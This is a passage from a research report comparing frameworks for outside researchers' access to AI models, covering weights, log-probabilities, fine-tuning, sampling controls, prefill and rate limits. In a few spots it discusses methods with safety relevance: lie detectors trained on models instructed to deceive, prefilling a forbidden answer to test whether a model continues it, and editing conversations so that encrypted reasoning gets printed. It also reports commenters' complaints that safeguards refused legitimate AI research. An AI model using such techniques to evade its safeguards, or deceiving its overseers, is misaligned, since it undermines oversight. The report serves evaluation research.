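The test compares experiments rather than permissions because researchers can often do without a given permission. For example, someone who can't see log-probabilities can still estimate them by running a prompt many times. Without the condition on cost, a researcher with unlimited money could work around many restrictions, and the test would distinguish few levels of access. "Similar" also needs a fixed limit, such as no more than twice the cost. Even then, differences can build up over several levels. If each of four steps doubles the cost of an experiment, every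 step passes, but the experiment costs 16 times as much at the top level as at the bottom, so the top level fails the test when compared with the bottom.

Access to a model's weights includes most other kinds of access to the same model. With the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware, a researcher can compute any of the model's activations, logits and gradients. The researcher can also fine-tune the model, run ablations, change sampling settings and prefill responses.

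A full set of log-probabilities is also nearly as good as the logits. At a temperature of 1, the two are related by:

log p_i = u_i − log Σ_j exp(u_j)

The last term is the same for every token, so log-probabilities preserve all the differences between logits and lose only one number at each position. In the four-word example with "all", "the", "your" and "that", the formula subtracts about 2.01 from each logit. Recovering all the differences requires log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but OpenAI's API returns at most 20.

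Whether deeper access includes shallower access can depend as much on hardware as on permission. A university that has the weights of a large open model but can't afford the processors to run it can't use those weights even for plain queries.

### The price of not seeing probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a particular question, and can see only its replies. The researcher runs the prompt n times and counts. If the true probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, r, and rearranging gives the number of runs:

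n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

For p = 0.001 and r = 0.2, this is 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.04), or about 25,000 runs. The researcher would see "yes" roughly 25 times, and the estimate would fall between 0.0008 and 0.0012 about two times in three. Common answers take far fewer runs to measure. For the same precision, the word "all" in the toy example, which has a probability of 0.44, takes 32 runs, and a one-in-a-million answer takes 25 million. With log-probabilities, a single reading gives p directly.

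Sampling gives no useful estimate of the probability of very rare answers. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, if the probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero. The average therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

Whether 25,000 runs are expensive depends on the project. With a 500-token prompt, they use 12.5 million input tokens, which would have cost $37.50 at the $3 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. That is a small expense for a researcher with one question. For 1,000 questions, the cost would have been $37,500, compared with $1.50 for running each question once with log-probabilities. These figures exclude the charge for output. A query-only profile might therefore pass the test only for small studies.

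Log-probability access can also leave out the token a researcher needs. OpenAI's API lists at most the 20 most likely tokens, and a token with a probability of 0.001 may well rank below them, so the researcher has to go back to sampling to measure its probability.

### Answers with many possible wordings

A researcher can also use log-probabilities to compute the probability of a specific long answer by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This takes a single run if the interface can score text that the researcher supplies.

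Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how language models memorise their training data in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, that it would continue with the exact original text.

Researchers more often want the total probability of a whole class of answers. In the *Gatsby* example, the original continuation and two slight variants had a combined probability of about 0.36. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it by at most two tokens, far too many to score one by one. Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring such a class reliably takes about 100,000 samples if its total probability is 0.001. By the formula above,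 that gives a relative standard error of 10%.

A researcher who can see next-token probabilities can estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage nearly verbatim with less computation than sampling requires. Cooper and colleagues extend the passage one token at a time, keep the 20 or so most likely partial versions at each step, and add up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough to the original. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the true probability. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On a *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, it found 89% of the probability they had estimated from 10,000 samples, whereas 20 ordinary samples produced no match.

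The search works because memorised text has only a few likely wordings, but instructions for making a dangerous chemical could be written in many ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares three ways to measure the risk that a model will provide such instructions. With log-probabilities, a single run gives the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a revealing keyword within that answer. The third measure, the probability that a randomly drawn answer contains useful instructions, is closest to what Jones and colleagues want to know, but estimating it directly takes repeated sampling, which uses a lot of compute.

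A model that reasons before it answers poses the same problem. "Yes" can follow countless chains of thought, so its overall probability is a sum over all of them. A log-probability at the end of one chain gives only the chance of "yes" after that chain.

Even when researchers have to sample, probabilities can make each sample more informative. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes a way to reduce the error of an estimate by reusing the next-token probabilities from when the model wrote each sample. Another technique, importance sampling, draws answers from a source that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects for this by weighting each answer, normally using the probability that the original model would write it. For most prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 such samples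 gave estimates of harmful behaviour close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

Researchers limited to queries also have shortcuts, so the formula gives the number of queries needed for plain sampling, which is not always the minimum. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts of a given kind trigger rare behaviour, and includes tests of excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those estimates cover a range of prompts, however. A researcher who has one fixed prompt and can see only the replies has little choice but to keep sampling.

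### Exchange rates between access and queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could access, its number of queries or transcripts, and its size. The amount of one resource needed to replace another differed greatly between their three tasks.

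In the first task, the auditor estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. For all but the smaller auditors, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that deeper access helped so little, because an auditor with enough queries can calculate both averages from the model's outputs.

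The second task gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the substitution. Goyal and colleagues scored this using AUROC, the chance that the auditor rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. When auditors could see only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, their AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or how many queries they had. It improved only when they could see the raw score behind the prediction or the hidden layers.

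The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, auditors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. For Mistral's model, however, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

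These exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and a better method might get more out of the same access. But the results do show that whether queries are an adequate substitute for internals depends on the question under study.

Deeper access sometimes made the auditors worse. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lies. For one kind, scores were highest with log-probabilities and fell modestly when the detectors also used hidden layers, perhaps because they had learned details specific to their training examples. This result doesn't contradict the dominance test, since an auditor with access to hidden layers can ignore them. However, the auditor needs to know when to do so, and deeper access doesn't provide that knowledge.

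### Pairs that have no ranking

Suppose two researchers can query the same model, but one can also fine-tune it and the other can also see its log-probabilities. The first can test whether a few new examples bring back an ability that safety training suppressed, which the second can't determine from the original model's probabilities. The second can measure the probability of a one-in-a-million answer in a single run, while the first would need about 25 million runs. If cost didn't matter, the first could estimate most probabilities by sampling and so do almost everything the second can, but with similar budgets each can do things the other can't.

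Viewing a model's internals and changing them are also different permissions. A researcher who can only view activations may find that a chatbot represents its users' politics, but can't remove that signal to see whether it affects the answers. Someone who can only ablate components may learn that removing one changes the answers without learning what information it carried.

The interface determines whether a company can let researchers change a model's activations without also revealing them. Researchers who can only set activations to zero learn little about the original values. But if they can substitute any value and see exactly how the output changes, they can search for the value that leaves the output unchanged, which is probably the original.

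Access to the weights doesn't include access to the training data, or vice versa. Some of the data can be recovered from the weights. Cooper and colleagues extracted 2.57% of the Wikipedia sequences they tested from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, counting near-copies. They already had the original text and were checking whether the model would reproduce it, so someone with only the weights would have a harder time. A passage that can't be extracted may also still have been in the training data. A researcher with the full dataset could in principle train a similar model, but this would be enormously expensive and wouldn't produce the same weights.

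A researcher with the weights may know less about a product than its customers do, because the system prompt and filters don't come with the weights. Without the filters, the researcher can't test whether they stop a dangerous request. Customers can run that test, although they can't remove the filters.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, give the example of a financial advice firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data. The firm can examine its logs, its prompts and the document store from which the assistant retrieves information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the developer's access white-box and the firm's grey-box. If the cause is a corrupted document and the developer has no copy of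 the store, only the firm can find it, even though these labels suggest that the developer can see more.

Access levels are harder still to compare when they apply to different models, such as when one researcher has the weights of a weaker model and another can query a stronger one. Seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words and then using the letters in their place. GPT-4 did this easily, but large open models struggled. The researcher questioned whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task.

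The example will be out of date by now, but the same problem arises whenever an ability appears first in closed models. Researchers can query the stronger model to confirm that it has the ability and to measure the ability's limits. They can run almost any experiment on a weaker model if they have its weights, but that model may not have the ability at all.

The diagram below shows part of the ordering for a single model. A line means the upper profile dominates the lower one for a researcher with enough hardware. Every profile includes queries except "training data", which means the data alone. "Log-probabilities" means values for the whole vocabulary.

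```
            weights + training data
              /                 \
          weights          training data
             |
  log-probabilities + fine-tuning
        /                \
log-probabilities    fine-tuning
        \                /
             queries
```

Access to log-probabilities doesn't include fine-tuning, or the reverse, and the same is true of the weights and the training data. A ladder of access levels therefore has to place one member of each pair above the other or grant both at the same level. Access to the finished product, with its filters, would be a separate branch, because none of these profiles provides it.

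The diagram is also accurate only if each permission reveals no more than the company intended. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its layers. One researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought that any interface for experimenting on internals would reveal the number and sizes of a model's components, even if it hid their values. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to be a serious security risk, but sharing certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. Researchers may therefore have deeper access than the company meant to grant.

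### Where the frameworks disagree

If access had one natural order, different authors should put the same permission in roughly the same place. They often don't.

| Permission or information | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues: types of access | Charnock and colleagues: levels | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | White-box or de facto white-box | Grey-box | AL2 | Not placed |
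| Some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | None before AL3, which gives full access | White-box |
| Earlier versions or checkpoints | Outside-the-box | Black-box | AL1 | White-box |
| Detailed training data | Outside-the-box | Comprehensive information | AL3 | White-box |
| System prompt | Outside-the-box, as a deployment detail | Minimal information | AL1 | Grey-box |
| Design and performance of filters | Not placed | Substantial information | AL1 | Not placed |

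Casper and colleagues (2024) include the ability to fine-tune in their definition of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues (2026), who include Casper, repeat that definition, but their table puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and counts fine-tuning as white-box only when it uses a custom loss. If evaluators report that they had "grey-box access", readers who know the 2024 paper will assume that they couldn't fine-tune the model, while readers of the 2026 paper may assume that they could.

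Fine-tuning can reasonably be grouped with deep access or placed lower. The disagreement arises because depth can mean either how much of the model a method affects or how much of it the researcher sees. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but a company can run it on its own servers without showing the researcher any internals.

Checkpoints appear in three different categories for a similar reason. Charnock and colleagues take checkpoint access to mean permission to prompt earlier versions of a model, so they count it as black-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun take it to mean possession of the saved files, from which an investigator could extract nearly everything else.

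Frameworks classify access to training data differently depending on their purpose. Casper and colleagues separate it from the other kinds of access because it concerns how the company built the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who want to reconstruct the causes of an accident, put both weights and training data under white-box access. This is reasonable for the model's developer, who is the most likely party to hold the weights and usually holds the data as well, but it poorly describes an outside researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model and never seen its training data.

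The levels that Charnock and colleagues propose also do not match their own tables. They describe AL1 as black-box access with minimal information, yet it includes the filters' design and performance figures, which they class as substantial in their table of information types. They describe AL2 as grey-box access with substantial information, but it adds nothing to AL1 on training data or safeguards. AL2 therefore lacks facts that they class as substantial, such as the proportion of training data with dangerous uses.

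The table of model access also lists logits and some activations as grey-box, but AL2 includes neither logits nor activations. Charnock and colleagues say grey-box access allows attacks on a model's internal values, but an evaluator with exactly AL2 access couldn't run those attacks. Someone who read only the short description of AL2 would reasonably expect them to be possible.

Charnock and colleagues put filter details in AL1 because the EU Code expects outside evaluators to assess a model's safeguards, which is hard to do without knowing how they work. They left further training data out of AL2 because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed it. The levels therefore reflect current practice and the Code's demands as well as depth of access, and these criteria don't always rank types of access in the same order.

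### The case for keeping the ladders

These frameworks are offered as rougher guides than their numbered levels might suggest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their three categories "coarse procedural shorthand" and accept that access is often fragmented. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but not system prompts. They keep the categories because an investigator needs to know early on what evidence is available. For that purpose, a rough answer at the start may be more useful than an exact one later.

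Charnock and colleagues call their levels descriptive and preliminary, and expect to revise them as practice changes. Their main aim is to help companies, evaluators and policymakers understand one another. They say readers should use the taxonomy "as a menu" and choose the level of each kind of access that suits their case. Brundage and colleagues also use the word "menu" for their four assurance levels. There is a stronger case for treating those levels as ordered, because at each step the auditors take less on trust and verify more for themselves.

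The comparison with a menu is a good defence of the tables of access types, from which a company can pick individual items. It is less convincing for AL1 to AL3, because each level requires a fixed set of items. A company that offers fine-tuning, log-probabilities and full activations but no helpful-only model has not reached even AL1. Its evaluators could run experiments that are impossible at AL2, yet the company would rank below one that offers only what AL1 requires.

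This fault is serious if a regulator uses the levels as pass marks but minor if evaluators use them as abbreviations, because an evaluator can name the nearest level and list the exceptions. METR's model access to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would be "AL1 without earlier checkpoints", which is almost as short as "AL1".

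## Sampling controls, tooling and other needs the ladders omit

Ladders mostly rank which parts of a model people can reach, so two evaluators on the same level may not be able to run the same study. For example, both could truthfully report "AL1 without earlier checkpoints" when one can set the temperature, write the start of the model's reply (prefill) and query the same version for a year, while the other has a fixed temperature, no prefill and a version that the company retires halfway through the work.

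### What temperature and top-p change

If a model gives three possible next tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities under the softmax formula are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, which has the same effect as doubling every logit, they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

If these tokens are the possible answers to a test question, the temperature changes the model's score. When the first answer is correct, the model gets the question right 67% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% at 0.5. When the second is correct, its accuracy falls from 24% to 12%. The weights and prompt are the same at both temperatures, so two groups can't compare their benchmark results without knowing which temperature each used.

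Temperature matters even more in safety tests, which often look for rare answers. If the third token is the dangerous one, a tester who draws 20 replies has an 85% chance of seeing it at least once at a temperature of 1, but only a 27% chance at 0.5. Researchers can raise the temperature to search for rare failures, or lower it to see what the model does most consistently. They can also check whether a safeguard that works at the default temperature still works at others. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which makes results easier to repeat, although hosted models can still vary slightly between runs.

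Top-p removes unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.91, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only those two and the third can never appear. Companies usually cut off much less than that, but even a small cut affects anyone who measures rare behaviour. Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025, and customers could set it back. For Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud service, however, 0.99 is the only value customers may set, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. The earlier formula for counting rare answers works only if every answer can appear. If likelier tokens add up to 99%, a token with a probability of 0.001 won't appear in 25,000 runs or any larger number.

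### Writing a sampler

Some experiments need a sampling method that no company offers. For example, the search that Cooper and colleagues used to measure memorised text keeps about 20 partial passages at each step instead of drawing one token at random. A researcher who writes such a sampler repeats three steps: get the logits for the next token, choose a token by the new rule, and add it to the reply. The first step requires access to logits, or to log-probabilities for enough of the vocabulary. The third requires prefill, because the model has to continue from text that the researcher chose.

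Logits alone let a researcher control only the first token of the reply. Prefill lets the researcher force any opening, but without logits they don't know how likely the model was to write it.

Prefill can, however, replace a missing temperature setting, though it takes many more runs. To imitate a temperature of 0.5, the researcher requests one token twice at a temperature of 1 and keeps it only if both runs agree. The chance that both runs give a particular token is its probability squared, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling them is exactly what a temperature of 0.5 does. In the example, the runs agree 51% of the time, and the accepted tokens have probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Each accepted token takes about four runs, so a 200-token reply would take about 800 if every token were like this one. Prefill carries each accepted token into the next step, so if the company withdraws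 prefill as well, the method works only for one-token answers.

Prefill lets a tester write the first line of a forbidden answer and see whether the model continues or stops. It also lets a researcher cut a finished reply after, say, its fifth sentence, have the model complete it 100 times, and repeat this at other points to find where the outcome became fixed.

### Controls that companies have withdrawn

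Anthropic extended prefill to work with tools in January 2025, then withdrew prefill from its new models just over a year later. The table shows how the settings available to ordinary customers changed in 2026, according to Anthropic.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejects any temperature, top-p or top-k except the default |
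| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same limits on sampling as Opus 4.7 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | No prefill, no way to turn reasoning off, and no raw reasoning |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Rejects non-default sampling settings |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings and prefill can both cause errors |

The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, keep the restrictions on sampling settings and prefill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three sampling settings, including top-k, which limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. It also tells them to replace prefill with instructions in the system prompt. Instructions can often produce a particular format, which many commercial customers used prefill to do, but they don't let a researcher make the model continue a reply from an exact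 point.

OpenAI ties sampling controls to reasoning, as it does log-probabilities. OpenAI says developers using the GPT-6 family have to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol therefore have no sampling controls.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reported that two of Google's models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept all three sampling settings but ignore them. This is worse for research than an error message, because a researcher who ran an experiment at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would get three sets of replies drawn in the same way and might conclude that temperature makes no difference. EvoLink, an AI vendor, quotes Google's warning that future model generations will return an error instead. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released in October, should therefore do so unless Google has changed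 its plans.

The companies have said little about why they changed their sampling controls. Anthropic and OpenAI list the changes in their developer notes without giving a reason. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* had already advised developers to keep the temperature at 1 for the best results, so Google may have decided that other settings mostly made results worse.

Anthropic has explained a related restriction, on editing conversations. Its models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with each new message so that the model can pick up where it left off. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a request now fails if the text before a reasoning block has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people who edited that text could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, then use it to train a rival model, which is called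 distillation. Prefill might help with distillation too, but Anthropic has not given that as its reason for withdrawing prefill.

The restriction affects a common kind of experiment, in which a researcher changes one earlier message to see how the rest of the conversation turns out. The researcher can remove the affected reasoning blocks, but then the model has both a different message and less of its earlier reasoning. To separate the two effects, the researcher has to remove the same blocks from the unedited conversation, which means studying a model without its earlier reasoning. Replication is also harder because, on several recent models, only the account that produced a reasoning block, or one linked to it, can use the block. If another university sends the same transcript, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning and answers without it.

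A customer who moved from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 lost sampling controls that some studies need. Even so, the customer has black-box access to both models under Casper and colleagues' definition, and both are API models on Solaiman's gradient. The loss would appear on Bucknall and Trager's list. AL2 requires a choice of sampling method, so Anthropic's standard service for its newest models falls short of AL2 on that point alone.

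Query access has also grown in ways the labels don't reflect. In June 2026 Anthropic raised its rate limits without lowering them for anyone, and several of its models now accept a million tokens at once. A group that tests how models handle very long documents has better access than it did in 2024.

### What else a study can depend on

The table gives examples of frameworks that include each of these needs and frameworks that don't.

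| Need | Covered by | Not covered by |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling controls | Bucknall and Trager; AL2 | Casper and colleagues; Solaiman's gradient |
| Prefill | None of these as a separate item | Bucknall and Trager; AL1 to AL3 |
| Raw reasoning text | AL1; EU Code | Bucknall and Trager |
| Switchable safeguards | AL1; EU Code | Bucknall and Trager |
| Stable versions | Bucknall and Trager's research API | Their 19 permissions; AL1 to AL3 |
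| Price and rate limits | Solaiman and colleagues (cost); EU Code (free access for some evaluators) | Casper and colleagues; AL1 to AL3 |
| The researcher's own compute | Solaiman and colleagues | Bucknall and Trager; AL1 to AL3 |
| Documentation | Casper and colleagues; White and colleagues; AL1 to AL3 | Solaiman's gradient, for hosted models |
| Engineering help | Casper and colleagues | Bucknall and Trager; AL1 to AL3 |
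| Evaluation tools | White and colleagues (Class II) | Bucknall and Trager; AL1 to AL3 |

**Raw reasoning.** Anthropic has shown less of its models' reasoning over time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could display it step by step in February 2025. The Claude 4 models, released that May, returned a summary by default and encrypted the full text. Since Fable 5, customers of Anthropic's most capable line have been able to get at most a summary. They can see how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so a researcher can test whether harder questions produce longer reasoning but can't check whether the model considered cheating. An outside evaluator with access to the raw reasoning can check this, even though the evaluator, like an ordinary customer, only sends queries.

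**Switchable safeguards.** Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5's requests and replies, and labels the requests they block with categories such as "cyber" and "bio". These labels help researchers tell a blocked request from the model's own refusal, but they don't show what the model would have answered. Customers can also have a different model answer blocked requests automatically, which is convenient in a product but would invalidate a test of Fable if the tester overlooked it.

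**Stable versions.** Anthropic usually announces a model's retirement about two months ahead. It released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it exactly a year later. Researchers can request continued access to several retired models, including Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. This is one of the few permissions a major company offers specifically to researchers, and a ladder based on parts of the model does not cover it.

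Providers can also change what researchers get when they request a model by name. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a group that repeated an old experiment without reading the notice would have tested the wrong model. In March, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and said that some results might improve. Anthropic announced in November that text from Opus 4.7, by then almost seven months old, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text. Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if the customer changes the sampling settings, which suggests that the watermark affects how the software draws tokens. That could affect a study of the model's word choices.

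**Price and rate limits.** Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the input for the earlier example of 25,000 runs with a 500-token prompt would cost $100. Reasoning is billed as output, and customers can't turn it off. If the model reasons for 500 tokens before each answer, the runs cost another $500, and 1,000 such questions would cost $600,000 before any discount. Without reasoning, a one-word answer would add almost nothing to the input cost, so most of the bill comes from being unable to turn reasoning off.

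A group with enough money still faces rate limits, which cap how much it can send in a given time. At 1,000 requests a minute, 25,000 runs take 25 minutes, while at 10 a minute they take almost two days. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has lower token limits than the cheaper Opus 5.5 in every customer tier. Studies of refusals also cost more because, since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the model wrote nothing.

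Some groups can't use a model because of how the company handles data. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 for 30 days and makes exceptions only by express agreement. A hospital team whose ethics committee forbids outside storage of patient conversations would have to use another model, however much access Anthropic offered.

**Compute.** Hardware can limit work on hosted models as well as downloaded ones. Researchers who train probes on a hosted model's activations need storage for the activations and hardware for the training. If the company does this work for them, it has to provide computing time as well as permission.

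**Documentation, engineering help and tools.** Even experienced developers struggle to keep track of what each model allows. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a customer listed Claude Opus 4.8 as a competitor with full sampling controls and prefill, although Anthropic had already withdrawn the sampling controls from that model. The customer was right, though, that Google's restrictions would make studies hard to reproduce and stop safety researchers from testing a model across temperatures.

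A researcher who can ask the company's engineers about such things can avoid weeks of wasted work. Evaluation tools also save time by running a set of questions and scoring the answers, though a group with good programmers can build its own. Being able to do so became more important in June 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would close its Evals platform. Customers were still allowed to test its models, but those who relied on the platform needed a new way to do it.

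### Using a model and studying it

Companies' own staff face few of these limits. Nardo's *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from July 2026, calls the difference between what they can use and what outsiders can use the "model access gap". The outsiders include safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and grantmakers. Nardo's main concern is that AI will soon do a large share of research, so groups without the best models will fall behind those that have them. The post gives five causes of the gap, starting with the one Nardo expects to be most severe:

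1. Companies never release their best models, or release them only to selected partners.
2. They release the models months after their own staff start using them.
3. They add safeguards to the public versions.
4. They charge high prices or limit how much customers can use.
5. They don't let outsiders fine-tune the models or use similar techniques to get better results.

The second cause becomes more serious if progress speeds up. In a forecast Nardo uses, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast, so a three-month delay puts outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4. By May 2029, the speedups are 1,700 and 84 times, and the same delay puts outsiders behind by a factor of 20. These numbers are speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up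 less than software research.

When Nardo wrote, the strongest models were unavailable to the public. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for all customers on 9 June, but access was interrupted until 1 July. Nardo thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that this generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released newer models to ordinary customers.

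Nardo's post treats safeguards as a minor problem because researchers weren't complaining about them. Commenters disagreed with Nardo most on this point, and several complained about safeguards themselves. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had been a huge obstacle to their team's work on controlling AI systems. Another found that Fable 5 refused to help with research on training methods, even for toy models. But a third had used Fable 5 for about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models without any trouble. These are anecdotes, but they show that people with identical access can have very different experiences depending on their topic. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that relax the safeguards for approved cybersecurity work, but one commenter didn't know of any equivalent for AI research.

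Another respondent to Nardo distinguishes using AI to speed up work from studying the AI itself, and considers access for each about equally important. Someone studying a model needs fine-tuning, access to internals and prefill much more than someone using it to speed up work. Nardo ranks fine-tuning last because a company has presumably already trained its best model to do research tasks well. That argument is reasonable for a model used as an assistant, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

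Release delays also matter less for many studies. A researcher investigating how models represent their users' politics could learn a lot from a three-month-old model, while a group competing with a company's own staff would need access sooner. Researchers may need a version of a model that most users don't want. According to one commenter, OpenAI gave outsiders access to the base version of GPT-4 fairly freely around 2023, but few wanted it because the finished model was much more useful. A study of what later training changes would need the base version.

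Most access ladders focus on studying models. They rank access to an old model's activations above unlimited use of the newest model, which is right for interpretability research. The order should be reversed for a small team that wants AI to write its code and run its experiments. Researchers also use strong models to help them study weaker ones, so a classifier that blocks questions about training methods can slow down work on an open model whose weights the team already has.

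Nardo made the same distinction in the comments when someone mentioned METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Permission to test a model for a report doesn't necessarily include permission to use it for everyday research. A METR employee wrote that, as far as they knew, METR had disclosed its access only for models whose evaluations it had published. Some commenters thought this discretion was sensible, since other groups might otherwise pester companies for the same terms. Others thought it strange for safety organisations to keep quiet about restrictions on their work. Outsiders can't fully compare the access that different groups receive.

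It is also hard for a group to prepare for better access. Anthropic gave its restricted Mythos models to organisations whose software many people depend on, so a safety group with excellent security would not have qualified. Before Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, Nardo would have guessed that security would be the main obstacle for outside groups.

### When a list stops being a scale

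If a framework recorded every one of these needs, it would no longer rank anyone. The more items it contains, the more likely it is that each of two researchers has something the other lacks. A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. For any one permission, there are four possibilities: both researchers have it, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The first researcher has at least as much as the second in three of the four. If all four are equally likely and a framework has n independent permissions, the chance that two researchers can be ranked is:

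2 × (3/4)^n − (1/2)^n

The last term avoids counting identical profiles twice. The chance is 72% with three permissions, 11% with ten, and below 1% with Bucknall and Trager's 19. Real permissions aren't independent, because companies tend to grant several together, so the true figures should be higher. But adding price, version stability and engineering help would lower them, since these have little to do with how far someone can see into a model.

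The objection is persuasive against putting everything into one scale, but less so against recording these conditions next to it. A medical trial reports the dose and the length of treatment separately, and a model evaluation could do the same with its sampling settings, safeguards and exact model version. Software can handle much of this detail. Since March 2026, Anthropic has let programs look up what each of its models supports, and in October it added information on whether customers can turn reasoning off.

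A scale can also leave out whatever outsiders can get in other ways. Nardo thinks charities could pay for large amounts of model use if companies sold it without a markup, and a group can hire engineers or build its own evaluation tools. A team may be unable to do a study without these resources, but a grant can pay for them. Only the company can let researchers change the temperature on the public version of Opus 4.7 or see Fable 5.2's raw reasoning, so there is a stronger case for including these permissions in an access framework. Rate limits are harder to classify, because a company may raise them for a customer who pays more but can also refuse.

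## Evidence on what each form of access adds to research

Most published papers describe how the researchers accessed the model they studied, so they give a rough idea of which permissions researchers rely on. Experiments that vary access give stronger evidence. In these experiments, auditors with different permissions look for the same hidden problem, and someone who knows the answer scores them.

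### What 66 safety papers used

In the first week of April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected papers on AI safety. They started with work published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. This gave them 30 papers, and they added another 36 that cited those. They left out opinion pieces, literature reviews, philosophy and work mainly about reinforcement learning systems.

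| Field | Model built in-house | API | Open-source model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Nearly all of the 66 papers sent prompts to a model. A third of the evaluation papers used only an API, but no paper on alignment (making models behave as people want) or interpretability did. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Interpretability papers were the most likely to read or change a model's internals, which no major company's API allowed in 2023.

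Access also depended on the author's employer. Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the papers and used their own organisation's models in 26 of them. Academics wrote 18. Ten of these used open-source models, five used an API and one used a model the authors or their institution had built.

These counts don't measure how much researchers want each permission. The survey covers papers, so it misses research that a lack of access prevented. It also over-represents company research because the search began with a handful of AI organisations.

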